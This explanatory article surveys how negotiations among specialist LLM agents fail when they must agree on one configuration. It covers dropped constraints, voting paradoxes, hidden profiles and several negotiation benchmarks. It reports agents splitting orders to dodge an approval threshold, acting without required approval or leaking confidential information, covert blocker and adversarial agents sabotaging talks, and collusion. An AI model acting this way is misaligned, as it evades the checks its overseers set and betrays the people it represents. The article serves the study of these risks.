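# How Negotiations Fail When Specialist AI Agents Must Agree on One Configuration

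## Several specialists, one configuration

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model (a neural network that produces text by predicting what comes next) chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) calls this software scaffolding. The scaffolding gives the model information about its environment, keeps a memory of earlier steps, and turns the model's text into actions such as running a command or sending a message. Many agents work in a loop of planning a step, taking it, and reading the result.

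An agent's goals depend largely on its instructions. Before the work starts, an operator gives the agent a text called the system prompt, which can assign it a role such as reviewing changes for security or keeping the monthly bill down. The same model can fill either role. A specialist agent is one instructed to represent a single concern or stakeholder.

Many technical decisions involve several choices that have to fit together. Setting up a cloud service, for example, means choosing where it runs, who can reach it and what equipment guards it. A configuration assigns a value to every setting that the agents must decide together. An organisation may give several specialists a say in the same configuration, but they must agree on exactly one.

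Such a negotiation can fail in at least four ways. A dropped constraint is a requirement that stops restricting the final choice although nobody with authority waived it. Deference occurs when an agent gives up its position merely because the others hold a different one, without hearing any new reason. Collusion occurs when some of the agents coordinate toward an aim that breaks the rules or harms the joint objective. Deadlock occurs when progress stops before the agents adopt any configuration. Reid and colleagues list similar failures among the risks of running several agents inside one organisation: information loss between agents, conformity bias, collusion, and conversational loops that keep a task from finishing. They add that checking each agent separately will not rule these failures out, because they arise from the interaction between agents.

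### Why organisations use specialist agents

Organisations mostly acquire specialist agents because they already have specialised departments. Reid and colleagues describe business units automating their own work independently and replacing existing processes bit by bit. Human resources gets an agent for new hires, IT gets one that sets up accounts, and finance gets one for payroll. Soon the three need to exchange messages, although nobody planned them as a group.

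Organisations also have reasons to divide the work among specialist agents deliberately. A security agent needs vulnerability reports and firewall rules, a cost agent needs billing data, and an organisation may not want a single program to have access to everything. Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents*, propose giving agents different access privileges and logging their operations, so that engineers can trace a change to its origin. Separate agents may also make disagreement easier to see. When a single agent balances security against cost, its operators may see only the result, whereas they can read a message in which a security agent objects. How useful this is depends on whether the objection affects the outcome.

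Specialist agents are often the same base model with different instructions. Reid and colleagues describe this as the usual arrangement, since variety takes resources and standard parts are easier to maintain, and they warn that agents on the same model tend to have the same blind spots. Agreement among three such agents is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent ones.

Dividing work among agents is easier than dividing a decision. Yang and colleagues also propose an orchestrator, a program that divides work by sending each task to a suitable expert agent based on the task's complexity, timeline and budget. A new employee's payroll record and computer account are separate, so different agents can each finish one. But the number of regions in which a service runs is a single setting, and the security, cost and networking agents must all accept the same value.

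Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical retailer with two agents that control the same quantity and have no procedure for settling it. One agent keeps products in stock, and the other keeps cash from being tied up in unsold goods. The cash agent delays purchase orders, so the stock agent marks every order as critical. The cash agent then requires executive approval for orders above $10,000, and the stock agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. Both agents meet their targets, but the company loses its bulk discounts and its profits. Having the agents negotiate one joint configuration is meant to avoid this kind of conflict. One published system already has separate agents for security and cost.

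### Hard constraints and preferences

Judging such a negotiation requires distinguishing hard constraints from preferences. A hard constraint is a condition that a configuration must meet, however good it is in other respects. A preference is something an agent wants more of but may trade for something else. The distinction comes from constraint programming, the branch of AI in which a user states conditions and a general-purpose solver looks for values that meet them. Rossi, Venable and Walsh (2008), in *Preferences in constraint satisfaction and optimization*, explain it with the purchase of a PC. A minimum screen size is a constraint because the buyer will not consider anything smaller. The wish for a webcam or a low price is a preference because it makes some PCs more attractive without ruling any out. A configuration is feasible if it meets every agent's hard constraints.

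AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, makes a similar distinction in its design guidance. Customers might accept less reliability in a development environment to save money, or pay more for reliability in a critical system, but security and operational excellence are "generally not traded-off against the other pillars". The word "generally" allows some exceptions. Requirements often reach an agent as prose like this, and the agent has to judge how strict they are.

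Mistaking a preference for a requirement causes problems, and so does the reverse. Rossi and colleagues illustrate the first mistake with a university timetable. Room sizes and opening hours are real limits, while a teacher's dislike of Fridays is a preference. If the planner enters them all as constraints, the problem may become over-constrained, meaning that no timetable satisfies them all. The second mistake makes a real requirement negotiable. In the weighted schemes that Rossi and colleagues describe, each constraint has a weight and the solver looks for the largest total weight of satisfied constraints, so enough small preferences can outweigh a requirement.

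In *Towards Group-Based Configuration*, Felfernig, Atas and colleagues (2016) extended the framework from one decision-maker to a group. Their group-based configuration task consists of a set of variables, a list of permitted values for each variable, and a set of constraints. The constraints combine every stakeholder's requirements with shared rules about which values fit together. A solution gives every variable a value and satisfies every constraint. Felfernig and colleagues call the stakeholders' requirements "preferences", but they act as hard constraints because a solution must satisfy all of them. In their example, three stakeholders assign nine pieces of planned software to three releases. The options come from combining the variables' values rather than from a ready-made list, and even this small case has 3⁹, or 19,683, combinations before the constraints remove any.

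### A payment service with twelve configurations

A much smaller case is enough to show the failures. An organisation wants to run a payment service in the cloud and must choose three settings. The service can run in one or two regions, which are geographical areas where the cloud provider has data centres. Access can be public, from the open internet, or private, through restricted connections only. The service can have no traffic inspection, inspection equipment shared with other services, or dedicated inspection equipment. These choices give 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 configurations.

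One region costs $4,000 a month and two cost $7,000. Private access adds $1,000, shared inspection $500 and dedicated inspection $2,000. The worst latency, the longest delay users should experience, is 45 milliseconds with one region and 25 with two. Shared inspection adds 10 milliseconds and dedicated inspection adds 5.

Three specialist agents negotiate, and each has a hard constraint. Security requires private access and some form of inspection. Networking requires a worst latency of at most 40 milliseconds. Cost requires a bill of at most $9,000 a month.

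| Regions | Access | Inspection | Monthly cost | Worst latency | Whose constraint it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Public | None | $4,000 | 45 ms | Security, Networking |
| One | Public | Shared | $4,500 | 55 ms | Security, Networking |
| One | Public | Dedicated | $6,000 | 50 ms | Security, Networking |
| One | Private | None | $5,000 | 45 ms | Security, Networking |
| One | Private | Shared | $5,500 | 55 ms | Networking |
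| One | Private | Dedicated | $7,000 | 50 ms | Networking |
| Two | Public | None | $7,000 | 25 ms | Security |
| Two | Public | Shared | $7,500 | 35 ms | Security |
| Two | Public | Dedicated | $9,000 | 30 ms | Security |
| Two | Private | None | $8,000 | 25 ms | Security |
| **Two** | **Private** | **Shared** | **$8,500** | **35 ms** | **Nobody's** |
| Two | Private | Dedicated | $10,000 | 30 ms | Cost |

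The only feasible configuration has two regions, private access and shared inspection, at $8,500 and 35 milliseconds. No agent could have found it from its own constraint alone. Security's constraint allows four configurations, Networking's allows six and Cost's allows eleven, and only this one satisfies all three.

If somebody has collected all the constraints in one table, in a form that a constraint solver can use, the solver can return the feasible row at once and the agents have nothing to negotiate. In a negotiation, each agent starts with its own constraint and its own wishes, often in prose. The group reaches the feasible row only if the agents raise every constraint and keep it in force until the end.

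The example also becomes unsolvable if one agent overstates a preference. Suppose Security would like dedicated inspection but presents it as a requirement. Two regions, private access and dedicated inspection together cost $10,000, which is over budget, so no feasible configuration remains. Felfernig and colleagues call a smallest set of clashing requirements a minimal conflict set. Here it has four members: private access, dedicated inspection, the latency limit and the budget. Deleting any one of them makes the problem solvable again. To choose which to delete, Felfernig and colleagues suggest rules of thumb based on how many requirements each stakeholder would have to change. One rule keeps the largest number of changes for any stakeholder small, and another keeps the average small. Here every deletion takes one requirement from one agent, so both rules produce a four-way tie. They count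 dedicated inspection the same as the other three, even though it is only a preference.

### Voting on one setting at a time

Specialists answer different questions, so a vote may not be a good substitute for negotiation among them. Reid and colleagues note that several agents can correct one another's individual errors by voting, much as an average of many estimates can beat a single one. That is reasonable when the agents are all answering the same question.

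Suppose each agent votes for its ideal value on each setting. The security agent votes for private access, dedicated inspection and a single region, because one region leaves fewer places to defend. The cost agent votes for the cheapest option on every setting. The networking agent votes for two regions, with as little as possible between the user and the service.

| | Regions | Access | Inspection |
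|---|---|---|---|
| Security | One | Private | Dedicated |
| Cost | One | Public | None |
| Networking | Two | Public | None |
| Majority | One | Public | None |

The majority result costs $4,000 and has a worst latency of 45 milliseconds. It breaks both parts of Security's constraint and exceeds Networking's limit by 5 milliseconds. It differs from the feasible configuration on all three settings and is exactly what Cost asked for, although no agent had more than one vote.

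Counting votes shows which value each agent favours, but not how much depends on it. On access, Security has a hard constraint but loses by two votes to one. Networking is in the majority, but private access adds no latency in this example, so Networking could have accepted it without losing anything. It could also have accepted shared inspection, since latency stays at 35 milliseconds with two regions and shared inspection. The agents could not have compromised on a middle value for access, because there is no setting between public and private.

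Voting on the settings in sequence does not fix this. *Paradoxes of Multiple Elections*, by Conitzer and Xia, studies a procedure in which the group decides each issue by majority vote, knowing the results of the earlier votes. If the agents begin with the number of regions and each votes for its ideal number, a single region wins and no later vote can bring latency down to 40 milliseconds. If they begin with access or inspection, the first vote already breaks Security's constraint. Conitzer and Xia found that sequential voting can do badly by the standards of many common voting rules, but does much better when all voters rank the issues in the same order of importance. Specialists are unlikely to share a ranking, since each one's job is to put a different issue first.

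Voting on whole configurations does no better here. Each agent votes for its own ideal, so three configurations tie with one vote each, and none of them is feasible.

### The discursive dilemma

Philosophers and legal scholars are familiar with a closely related problem. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, begin with a case from the legal literature. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The law makes the defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant's conduct breached it. One judge finds a valid contract but no breach. Another finds conduct that would be a breach but no valid contract. The third finds both, and so finds the defendant liable. A majority therefore affirms the contract, a majority affirms the breach, and a majority denies liability. These majority votes are inconsistent even though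 each judge's own votes are consistent. The court can follow its votes on the premises and find the defendant liable, or follow its vote on the conclusion and find the defendant not liable. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma.

They proved that the trouble goes beyond majority rule. Take any procedure that turns individual judgments into collective ones and meets three conditions:

- it accepts every possible combination of consistent individual judgments;
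- it gives no individual special weight;
- it decides every proposition in the same way, from the individual judgments on that proposition alone.

No such procedure, including a two-thirds rule, can guarantee that the collective judgments are complete and consistent and include everything that follows from them.

In the payment vote, as in the court, each ballot ignores the links between questions. But each judge's own answers respect the law that connects them, whereas none of the three agents' ideals is feasible. Security's has a latency of 50 milliseconds, Networking's leaves the service public and without inspection, and Cost's fails on both latency and security. Unsurprisingly, these infeasible ballots give an infeasible result. If each agent had to submit a feasible ballot, all three would submit the same one, because only one exists.

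The budget alone, however, is enough to produce the paradox in its strict form. Grandi, in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, defines a paradox as a case in which every individual ballot satisfies a shared rule and the collective result breaks it. Let the shared rule be the $9,000 limit, and let the agents submit these ballots:

- two regions, private access, shared inspection, at $8,500;
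- two regions, public access, dedicated inspection, at $9,000;
- one region, private access, dedicated inspection, at $7,000.

All three are affordable. Taking the majority choice on each setting gives two regions, private access and dedicated inspection, a configuration that costs $10,000 and that nobody proposed. *The paradox of multiple elections* (Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour, 1998) describes this kind of result in referendums, where the winning combination of answers to three yes-or-no propositions can receive the fewest votes of the eight possible combinations.

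Grandi also proved that majority voting on yes-or-no issues always turns acceptable ballots into an acceptable result if and only if the shared rule can be broken down into conditions that involve at most two issues each. Security's and Networking's constraints meet this requirement because each just fixes individual settings (private access, some inspection, two regions). The budget doesn't, because it excludes one combination of three expensive choices, any two of which are affordable together. Budgets often work like this, and other limits on a total may too.

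Every solution List and Pettit consider requires giving something up. A group can let one person decide, or settle certain questions first and let the rest follow by logic. It can also require unanimity, which keeps the collective judgments consistent but may leave many questions open. List and Pettit expect that such a group would get nothing done in most situations. For the payment service, the natural thing to give up is treating the agents alike. Whatever the other two think, Security can veto any configuration with public access or no inspection, Networking can veto any slower than 40 milliseconds, and Cost can veto any above $9,000. The agents then apply their preferences to the remaining configurations. The result depends on the agents raising their real constraints, holding to them under pressure, and not using their vetoes for mere wishes.

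## Agreements that are valid, invalid or missed

The three agents responsible for the payment service could agree on any of its twelve configurations, but eleven of these would break at least one agent's hard constraint. Researchers often score negotiating agents by their agreement rate, the share of negotiations that end in a deal. By that measure, agreeing on any of the twelve would count as a success.

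An agent can get a perfect agreement rate by accepting every offer. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested agents that negotiate refunds, bills and sales on a person's behalf, and compared them with simple programs. One program that always took the first offer made a deal in all 1,435 scenarios, but in 99% of them the deal was worse than the person's stated limit. Another program, which never conceded, made a deal in 3% of scenarios but acted correctly in 13%, mostly because some scenarios had no acceptable deal and walking away was correct.

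The agreement rate also does little to distinguish capable agents, because nearly all of them score well. In *TERMS-Bench*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 13 language-model agents negotiate a price with a simulated buyer or seller. The strongest models closed almost every possible deal, but they differed in how good a price they got and how reliably they followed the rules.

### Four possible outcomes

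To judge a negotiation, an observer needs to know what the agents agreed on and whether an acceptable deal existed at all. An agent's acceptance threshold is the lowest value at which it should accept a deal, and it equals what the agent gets with no deal. There are then four outcomes:

- A valid agreement meets every party's hard constraints or acceptance threshold.
- An invalid agreement is one in which at least one party accepted less than its hard constraints or threshold allow.
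- A missed agreement is a negotiation that ends without a deal although a valid one existed.
- A justified refusal is a negotiation that ends without a deal because no valid one existed.

The payment service can produce all four.

| Outcome | Did a valid deal exist? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid agreement | Yes | The agents adopt two regions, private access and shared inspection. |
| Invalid agreement | Yes or no | Cost accepts two regions, private access and dedicated inspection, at $10,000 a month. |
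| Missed agreement | Yes | Security holds out for dedicated inspection, Cost refuses to pay for it, and the agents adopt nothing. |
| Justified refusal | No | The budget is only $8,000, which rules out the one configuration that suited everybody, and the agents adopt nothing. |

A missed agreement and a justified refusal both end without a deal, and only somebody who knows every party's constraints can tell them apart. This is why experimenters write the constraints themselves. Zhang and colleagues included cases in which the most the buyer would pay was less than the least the seller would take. They called the agreement rate in these cases a false-agreement rate, because any deal meant that the agent had accepted a loss. If these cases were pooled with the rest, an agent that accepts anything would score higher than one that never makes a mistake. When 90 negotiations out of 100 have a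 valid deal, the first agent agrees in 100% of them and the second in 90%. Outside the laboratory, nobody knows every party's constraints, although a solver can sometimes work out whether a deal exists.

### The negotiation as a formal game

Most experiments express constraints and preferences as points. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, define the game as follows. The parties negotiate over several issues, each with a short list of options. A deal *x* picks one option, *x*ₖ, for every issue *k*. Party *i* has a private score for each option, and its utility is the sum of its scores for the options in the deal:

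uᵢ(x) = Σₖ sᵢ,ₖ(xₖ)

Party *i* also has an acceptance threshold, βᵢ. It receives uᵢ(x) if the deal passes and βᵢ if the talks fail, so it should accept only if uᵢ(x) ≥ βᵢ. A passing rule sets how many parties must accept.

In one of the games, a delivery company wants permits for small freight depots at the kerbside. It can score at most 100, and its threshold is 62. Its favourite noise and environmental rules are worth 44 points, its favourite labour terms 26, and its favourite option on each of the other three issues 10. The company can accept its second choice on both noise (27 points) and labour (11 points) and still score 68. But if it accepts the noise option worth only 3 points, it scores at most 59, which is below its threshold, even if it gets its favourite option on every other issue.

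When an agent scores outcomes by adding up points, as in the weighted schemes that Rossi and colleagues describe, enough points elsewhere can outweigh a hard constraint. Suppose the payment service's security agent gives 40 points to private access, 40 to dedicated inspection, 20 to shared inspection and 20 to having a single region. The feasible configuration is worth 60 to it, but so are two configurations that break its hard constraint: a single region with public access and dedicated inspection, and a single region with private access and no inspection. With a threshold of 60, the agent would accept all three. *PieArena* (2026), a set of negotiation scenarios for language models, solves this by assigning a utility of minus infinity to any outcome that a party will not accept under any circumstances, so that no number of points elsewhere can make up for it.

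Under unanimity, a party that respects its own threshold cannot end up below it, but under a weaker passing rule the others can outvote it. If two votes out of three were enough for the payment service, and each agent voted according to its hard constraint, eight of the twelve configurations would pass, and seven of those would break one agent's constraint. The outvoted agent would have voted correctly, but the organisation would still have a configuration that is insecure, too slow or over budget.

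### The scorable negotiation games

This kind of test for language models goes back to *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023), which adapted a role-play exercise used to teach negotiation. Six parties discuss a large construction project. One proposes it, one pays for it, and the other four hope to benefit from it, want to restrict it or oppose it. They negotiate five issues with three to five options each, which makes 720 possible deals. A deal passes if it reaches the thresholds of at least five parties, including the proposer and the funder. By the paper's count, 55 deals pass, and 12 of those satisfy all six parties.

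The agents take 24 turns, four each, and then the proposer names a final deal. In the cooperative version, where every agent is told that any deal above its threshold is better than none, GPT-4 (OpenAI's leading model at the time) ended on a passing deal in 81% of games. The final deal satisfied all six parties in only 33% of games, which is the rate of valid agreement by the definition above. In another 48%, the deal passed without satisfying one party. The proposer suggested a passing deal at some point in every game, so in about a fifth of games it moved away from one it had already found. When Abdelnabi and colleagues changed the thresholds so that only 17 deals could pass, GPT-4's success rate fell from 81% to 30%.

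The experiments also included greedy and adversarial agents. A greedy agent was told to get as much as it could while still aiming for a deal. Success fell to 57% when one of the parties that wanted restrictions was greedy, and to 27% when the proposer was. An adversarial agent gained most if the talks failed, and was told to isolate one party by pushing deals that this party would oppose and others might support. Success was 63% when the adversary chose which party to isolate and 58% when its instructions named one. The models tested are now several generations old, but later experiments still use the design.

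### When one agent does as well as six

*Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (García, Hájková and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with other models and added a control in which the proposer received the shared description of the game and chose a final deal alone, without discussion. With GPT-4o Mini, six agents in discussion reached a passing deal in 8 games out of 10. The lone proposer did so in 9 out of 10 when it answered at once, and in 8 out of 10 when it could revise over six rounds.

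The lone proposer could do this because the description revealed much of what the parties wanted. It could infer without any conversation that a party called the Environmental League would oppose permanent ecological damage, or that neighbouring cities would want more compensation. It could then choose something in the middle. Once it had found a passing deal, further talks had little to offer, because almost every such deal could be improved for one party only by making another worse off.

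García and colleagues also noticed that the other five agents never voted. The software accepted a deal on an agent's behalf whenever the deal met that agent's threshold. An agent could not accept a bad deal or reject a good one, and could influence the result only by persuading the proposer. The researchers concluded that the game mainly tests whether a model can infer a compromise from the set-up and follow the required format, rather than how well it communicates or negotiates.

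This is a serious objection to the benchmark, but a weaker one to negotiation in general. If everybody's interests are obvious from their job titles, an organisation may well do better to ask one agent. In the payment service, they are only partly obvious. A lone agent could guess that a security department wants private access, but not that the budget is $9,000. If it guessed $10,000, it might add dedicated inspection and overspend. Discussion is useful here because it can bring out facts that the roles do not imply. The reproduction provides slight evidence of this. With Qwen 2.5 32B, six agents in discussion satisfied all six parties in 3 of 10 games, while the lone proposer, which gave the same answer every time, never did. Ten games per model are too few to settle the matter.

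### Agents that accept less than their minimum

When agents do make their own decisions, some accept deals they should refuse. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, had copies of nine models bargain as buyer and seller over the size and price of an order. They instructed both sides to reject any contract that would lose them money. Of 2,160 negotiations, 98.9% ended in agreement. The companies' top models never accepted a loss-making contract. Their middle tier did so in 0.6% of cases, and the weakest tier in 19.2%.

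Most of these failures came from two non-reasoning models, which do not work through a problem at length before answering. One side ended with a loss in 36.2% of GPT-4o-mini's negotiations and 20.0% of Qwen2.5-14B's. The rate was 2.9% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, which is in the weakest tier but does reason. The two non-reasoning models were also among the oldest, so Liang and Xu do not treat the lack of reasoning as a proven cause.

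Buyers made about four-fifths of the errors. A seller only has to compare the payment with its production costs, whereas a buyer has to estimate its revenue from uncertain demand. The payment service's agents differ in the same way. Security can check its constraint by reading the configuration, but Cost and Networking have to add up several numbers to check theirs. Liang and Xu recommend that software check the profit on every contract before a weaker model accepts it. Apart from miscalculating, agents can also yield to pressure from the others.

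Liu found that 48% of 13,755 agreements by 17 models breached a duty to the person the agent represented. The count includes agents that revealed confidential information or acted without the approval they needed, and most of the breaches did not involve accepting too little. Fifteen of the models made deals below the person's limit in at most 6% of scenarios, while the other two, both very small, did so in 13% and 26%. Agents had more trouble when the person tightened the limit partway through, and 13% of the agreements that followed met only the old limit.

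In Liu's results, ranking the 17 models by how often they made a deal gave nearly the same order as ranking them by how often they acted correctly. A high agreement rate may therefore be a sign of a better model, even though it cannot show that any particular agreement is sound. But the ranking is not always reliable, as a game with real votes shows.

### A game in which the agents vote

Sarker and colleagues changed the rules of the scorable games so that agents decide for themselves. Five parties negotiate over five issues with four options each, which gives 1,024 possible deals. The parties take turns proposing a complete deal, and the other four vote on it simultaneously and give their reasons publicly. The proposer is counted as voting in favour. The first deal to get four of the five votes is final, and the game ends after 15 rounds if no deal does.

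One party is a covert blocker. It pretends to have ordinary interests but wants the talks to fail, and no deal can reach its threshold. The other four are honest, and in the main version two of them are hard bargainers, told to reject a deal that barely reaches their threshold. Every game has 8 to 10 deals that meet the thresholds of all four honest parties. Those four votes are enough to pass a deal, so the blocker cannot prevent one alone.

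Sarker and colleagues had the same parties play 20 different games in a row and ran each series 10 times, for 200 games per condition. For each model, they report an agreement rate and a rate of invalid agreements, in which a party accepted a deal below its threshold. They do not say what the invalid rate is a percentage of, but it appears to be the number of agreements. GPT-5.4-Mini without reasoning agreed in 199 of 200 games (99.5%) and had an invalid rate of 67.8%. No whole number of games out of 200 gives 67.8%, but 135 out of 199 does. The other models' figures are also consistent with this.

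| Model | Games with an agreement | Invalid share of agreements | Valid agreements as a share of all games, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini without reasoning | 99.5% | 67.8% | 32% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini with reasoning | 95.5% | 14.7% | 81.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash with reasoning | 94.5% | 0.5% | 94% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast without reasoning | 66.5% | 45.9% | 36% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash with reasoning | 47.0% | 0.0% | 47% |
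| Grok-4.1-Fast with reasoning | 41.5% | 0.0% | 41.5% |

The last column follows from the other two. It is an upper limit because a deal can also pass when one honest party votes against it, if the blocker supports it.

GPT-5.4-Mini without reasoning had the highest agreement rate and the lowest rate of valid agreement. Its honest agents gained an average of 4.8 points over their thresholds, compared with 16.0 for the same model with reasoning. Gemini-2.5-Flash never accepted too little, but 53% of its games ended without a deal, and these were all missed agreements because a valid deal always existed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash avoided both mistakes, so an agent can reach good deals without accepting bad ones.

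### One vote short

Failed games often came very close to agreement. In about 90% of the failed games where Gemini agents scored their trust in one another, an honest party proposed a deal that met every honest party's threshold, but the blocker and one hard bargainer voted it down. For Grok with reasoning, the share was up to 48%. A deal can pass with only one rejection, and the blocker provides that one, so all the honest parties have to accept. The agents that cast the deciding vote recognised this in their private reasoning in only 0.8% of cases. Some of this stubbornness comes from the agents' instructions, so the failure rates are not an estimate for specialist agents in general. But an organisation that tells its security agent to press hard for security may get similar results.

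The trust scores were meant to help agents recognise the blocker. After each game, every agent privately scores each of the others between 0 and 1, starting from 0.5. Agents carry no other information from one game to the next. Sarker and colleagues compared three ways of producing the scores. In the first, the agent counts each party's reliable and unreliable actions, and software turns the counts into a score of (P + 1) / (P + N + 2), where P and N are the accumulated positive and negative evidence. Each game adds at most one unit of evidence, and older evidence gradually fades. One entirely positive game raises a score from 0.5 to 0.67, and one entirely negative game lowers it to 0.33. In the second, the agent applies a rubric with five measures, such as how often a party helped to reject a deal that failed by a single vote. In the third, the agent chooses its own criteria.

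All three scoring methods detected the blocker well. By the fifth game of the main version, agents gave the blocker a lower score than every honest party in 82.5% to 100% of their assessments. The scores did not lead to many more deals. Agents that had the scores but no advice on using them still failed to agree in 47.0% to 64.5% of games, depending on the model, the scoring method and the mix of parties. None of these conditions was a statistically significant improvement on having no scores.

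Sarker and colleagues then added guidance for the agents, telling them that an acceptable deal backed by trusted parties was probably close to the best they could get, and that waiting for a distrusted party to stop blocking might leave them worse off than settling. They also advised proposers to count the votes they could win and not to make concessions for a vote they had already lost.

In games with one hard bargainer and three more flexible parties, Grok with reasoning reached agreement 35.5% to 45.0% of the time with scores alone and 58.0% to 68.5% with the guidance. To test whether the guided agents simply had better scores, Sarker and colleagues gave them the scores that unguided agents had produced. Agreement was still between 61.5% and 66.0%, so nearly all of the improvement came from how the agents used the scores. The scores still had to be informative. When every score stayed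 at 0.5, guided agents reached agreement 49.0% of the time, close to the 45.5% for agents with no scores or guidance. In the main version, with two hard bargainers, the guidance raised agreement by 5 to 11 points over scores alone, a gain small enough to be chance.

For Gemini-2.5-Flash, adding guidance to the trust scores did not significantly change agreement. The changes ranged from −3.5 to +4.0 points, even though Gemini had identified the blocker more accurately than Grok when both chose their own criteria. When a Gemini agent cast the vote that blocked an acceptable deal, it ignored or overrode the trust scores in its private reasoning in 74% to 94% of cases, compared with 10% to 16% for Grok. In one case, the agent noted its high trust in the proposer but decided that this was no reason to accept the proposal.

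## Constraints that are never raised

In the voting games, an honest party could protect itself by rejecting a deal, even if it never explained why. Many groups of agents have no such vote. They discuss the options, and then a coordinator or one of the agents writes the configuration. A constraint that its owner never mentions has no effect on that choice, and one raised after the other agents have agreed may have little effect.

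Suppose the payment service's security agent asks for inspection but never says that access must be private. It may take the rule for granted, or it may have missed a line in a long policy document. Three configurations now meet every constraint that the group has heard:

| Regions | Access | Inspection | Monthly cost | Worst latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Public | Shared | $7,500 | 35 ms |
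| Two | Private | Shared | $8,500 | 35 ms |
| Two | Public | Dedicated | $9,000 | 30 ms |

The first configuration costs $1,000 a month less than the second and is just as fast, so the Cost and Networking agents favour it. Their comparison is correct on cost and speed, and ten more rounds of comparing the two on those terms would not change the result. Only the Security agent can tell them that no configuration except the second is feasible.

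### The hidden-profile task

Psychologists call this kind of decision a hidden profile. Each member of a group receives some facts that everyone has and some that nobody else has. The shared facts favour a wrong option, and the group can identify the right one only by pooling the private facts. In the payment service, all the agents know the prices and latencies, which favour public access.

In the original experiment, described in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), Stasser and Titus asked groups of four students to choose a student body president from three candidates. Candidate A was the best, with eight good points and four bad ones, while the other two had four of each. In some groups, every member read everything. In the rest, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, and no good point was given to more than one member.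 A therefore looked poor to most individuals, although each group collectively knew all eight good points. The researchers warned everyone that the others might have information they lacked.

Of the 18 fully informed groups, 83% chose A, compared with only 18% of the 38 groups with divided information. Discussion tended to reinforce the mistake. In one version, which also hid most of candidate B's bad points, the share of students who preferred B rose from 61% before the discussion to 75% afterwards. The seven groups with divided information that did choose A all happened to include at least two members who favoured A from the start.

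Part of Stasser and Titus's explanation is simple probability. If each member has a chance *p* of mentioning a fact they know, independently of the others, the chance that a fact known to *n* members comes up is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 30%, a fact that all four members know has a 76% chance of coming up, compared with 30% for a fact that only one member knows. Members also tend to mention facts that support what they already prefer.

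Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) conducted a meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, a study of small groups, reports their finding that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when information was divided among members than when every member had all of it.

Specialist agents should be more likely than these groups of students to share what they know. A security agent's private constraint usually supports the position it is instructed to argue, whereas the students needed to share facts that favoured a candidate most of them did not want. The comparison is closer when an agent has a relevant rule but does not connect it with the decision.

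### HiddenBench

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) introduces HiddenBench, a version of the hidden-profile task for testing language models. HiddenBench has 65 tasks: three that the researchers wrote, five from human studies and 57 that GPT-4.1 generated. The researchers chose the 57 from 200 candidates, keeping those on which GPT-4.1's accuracy was at least 80% with all the facts and at most 20% with only one agent's share of them.

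In one task, four village leaders must choose where to evacuate. One knows that the water is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release more. The bridge would be usable if only one of these facts were true, but together they rule it out. The other two leaders hold facts that together rule out the tunnel to East Town. That leaves North Hill, which looks like the worst choice based on what all four leaders know, because a mudslide has blocked its walking trails.

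Li and colleagues tested 15 models from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama families, running each task ten times. They did not tell the agents that they had different information. Before discussion, between 8.2% and 21.7% of agents chose the right option, depending on the model. After discussion, an average of 30.1% did. A single agent with all the information chose it 80.7% of the time.

The best model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, reached 67.1% after discussion and 98.1% when given all the information. GPT-5-Nano gained nothing from discussion. These models are no longer current, but the gap persists in at least one later model. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) report in *Consilience* that DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 43.1% of HiddenBench tasks after an ordinary discussion and 95.4% when given all the information.

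People did somewhat better than GPT-4.1 on the three tasks that Li and colleagues wrote themselves. Human accuracy rose from 12.5% before discussion to 38.5% afterwards, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 0.8% to 23.3%, compared with 73.3% when it had all the facts.

More discussion did not close the gap. On the same three tasks, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 10.8% with five rounds to 23.3% with fifteen, then fell to 13.3% with twenty. Telling the agents that their information differed raised accuracy to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%. Assigning one agent in four to dissent more than doubled GPT-4.1's accuracy, to 49.2%, but cut Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%. Larger groups generally gained less from discussion, which added 35 points with three agents and less than one point with seven, although the larger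 groups were tested on only five tasks per size.

### Failing to share and failing to use

A group can miss the right option because nobody mentions a decisive fact, or because somebody mentions it and the others don't use it. To separate these causes, Li and colleagues changed the discussion on 18 of the tasks. In one version, software added everything an agent knew to its first message. In another, an extra agent summarised after each round what the others had disclosed. In a third, each agent spent two rounds giving one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong, then summarised the strongest evidence and the remaining doubts before voting.

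| Type of discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| With a secretary | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Two stages | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Full disclosure in the first round | 92.6% | 98.2% |

With full disclosure, GPT-4.1 gained 88.9 points but still failed 7.4% of the time. Nearly all of its errors on these tasks therefore came from agents not sharing facts, and at most a small part came from not using the facts that were shared. The cause of Gemini's errors is less clear. The secretary raised its accuracy by 54 points without adding new facts, so its agents had probably been losing track of some facts already in the discussion.

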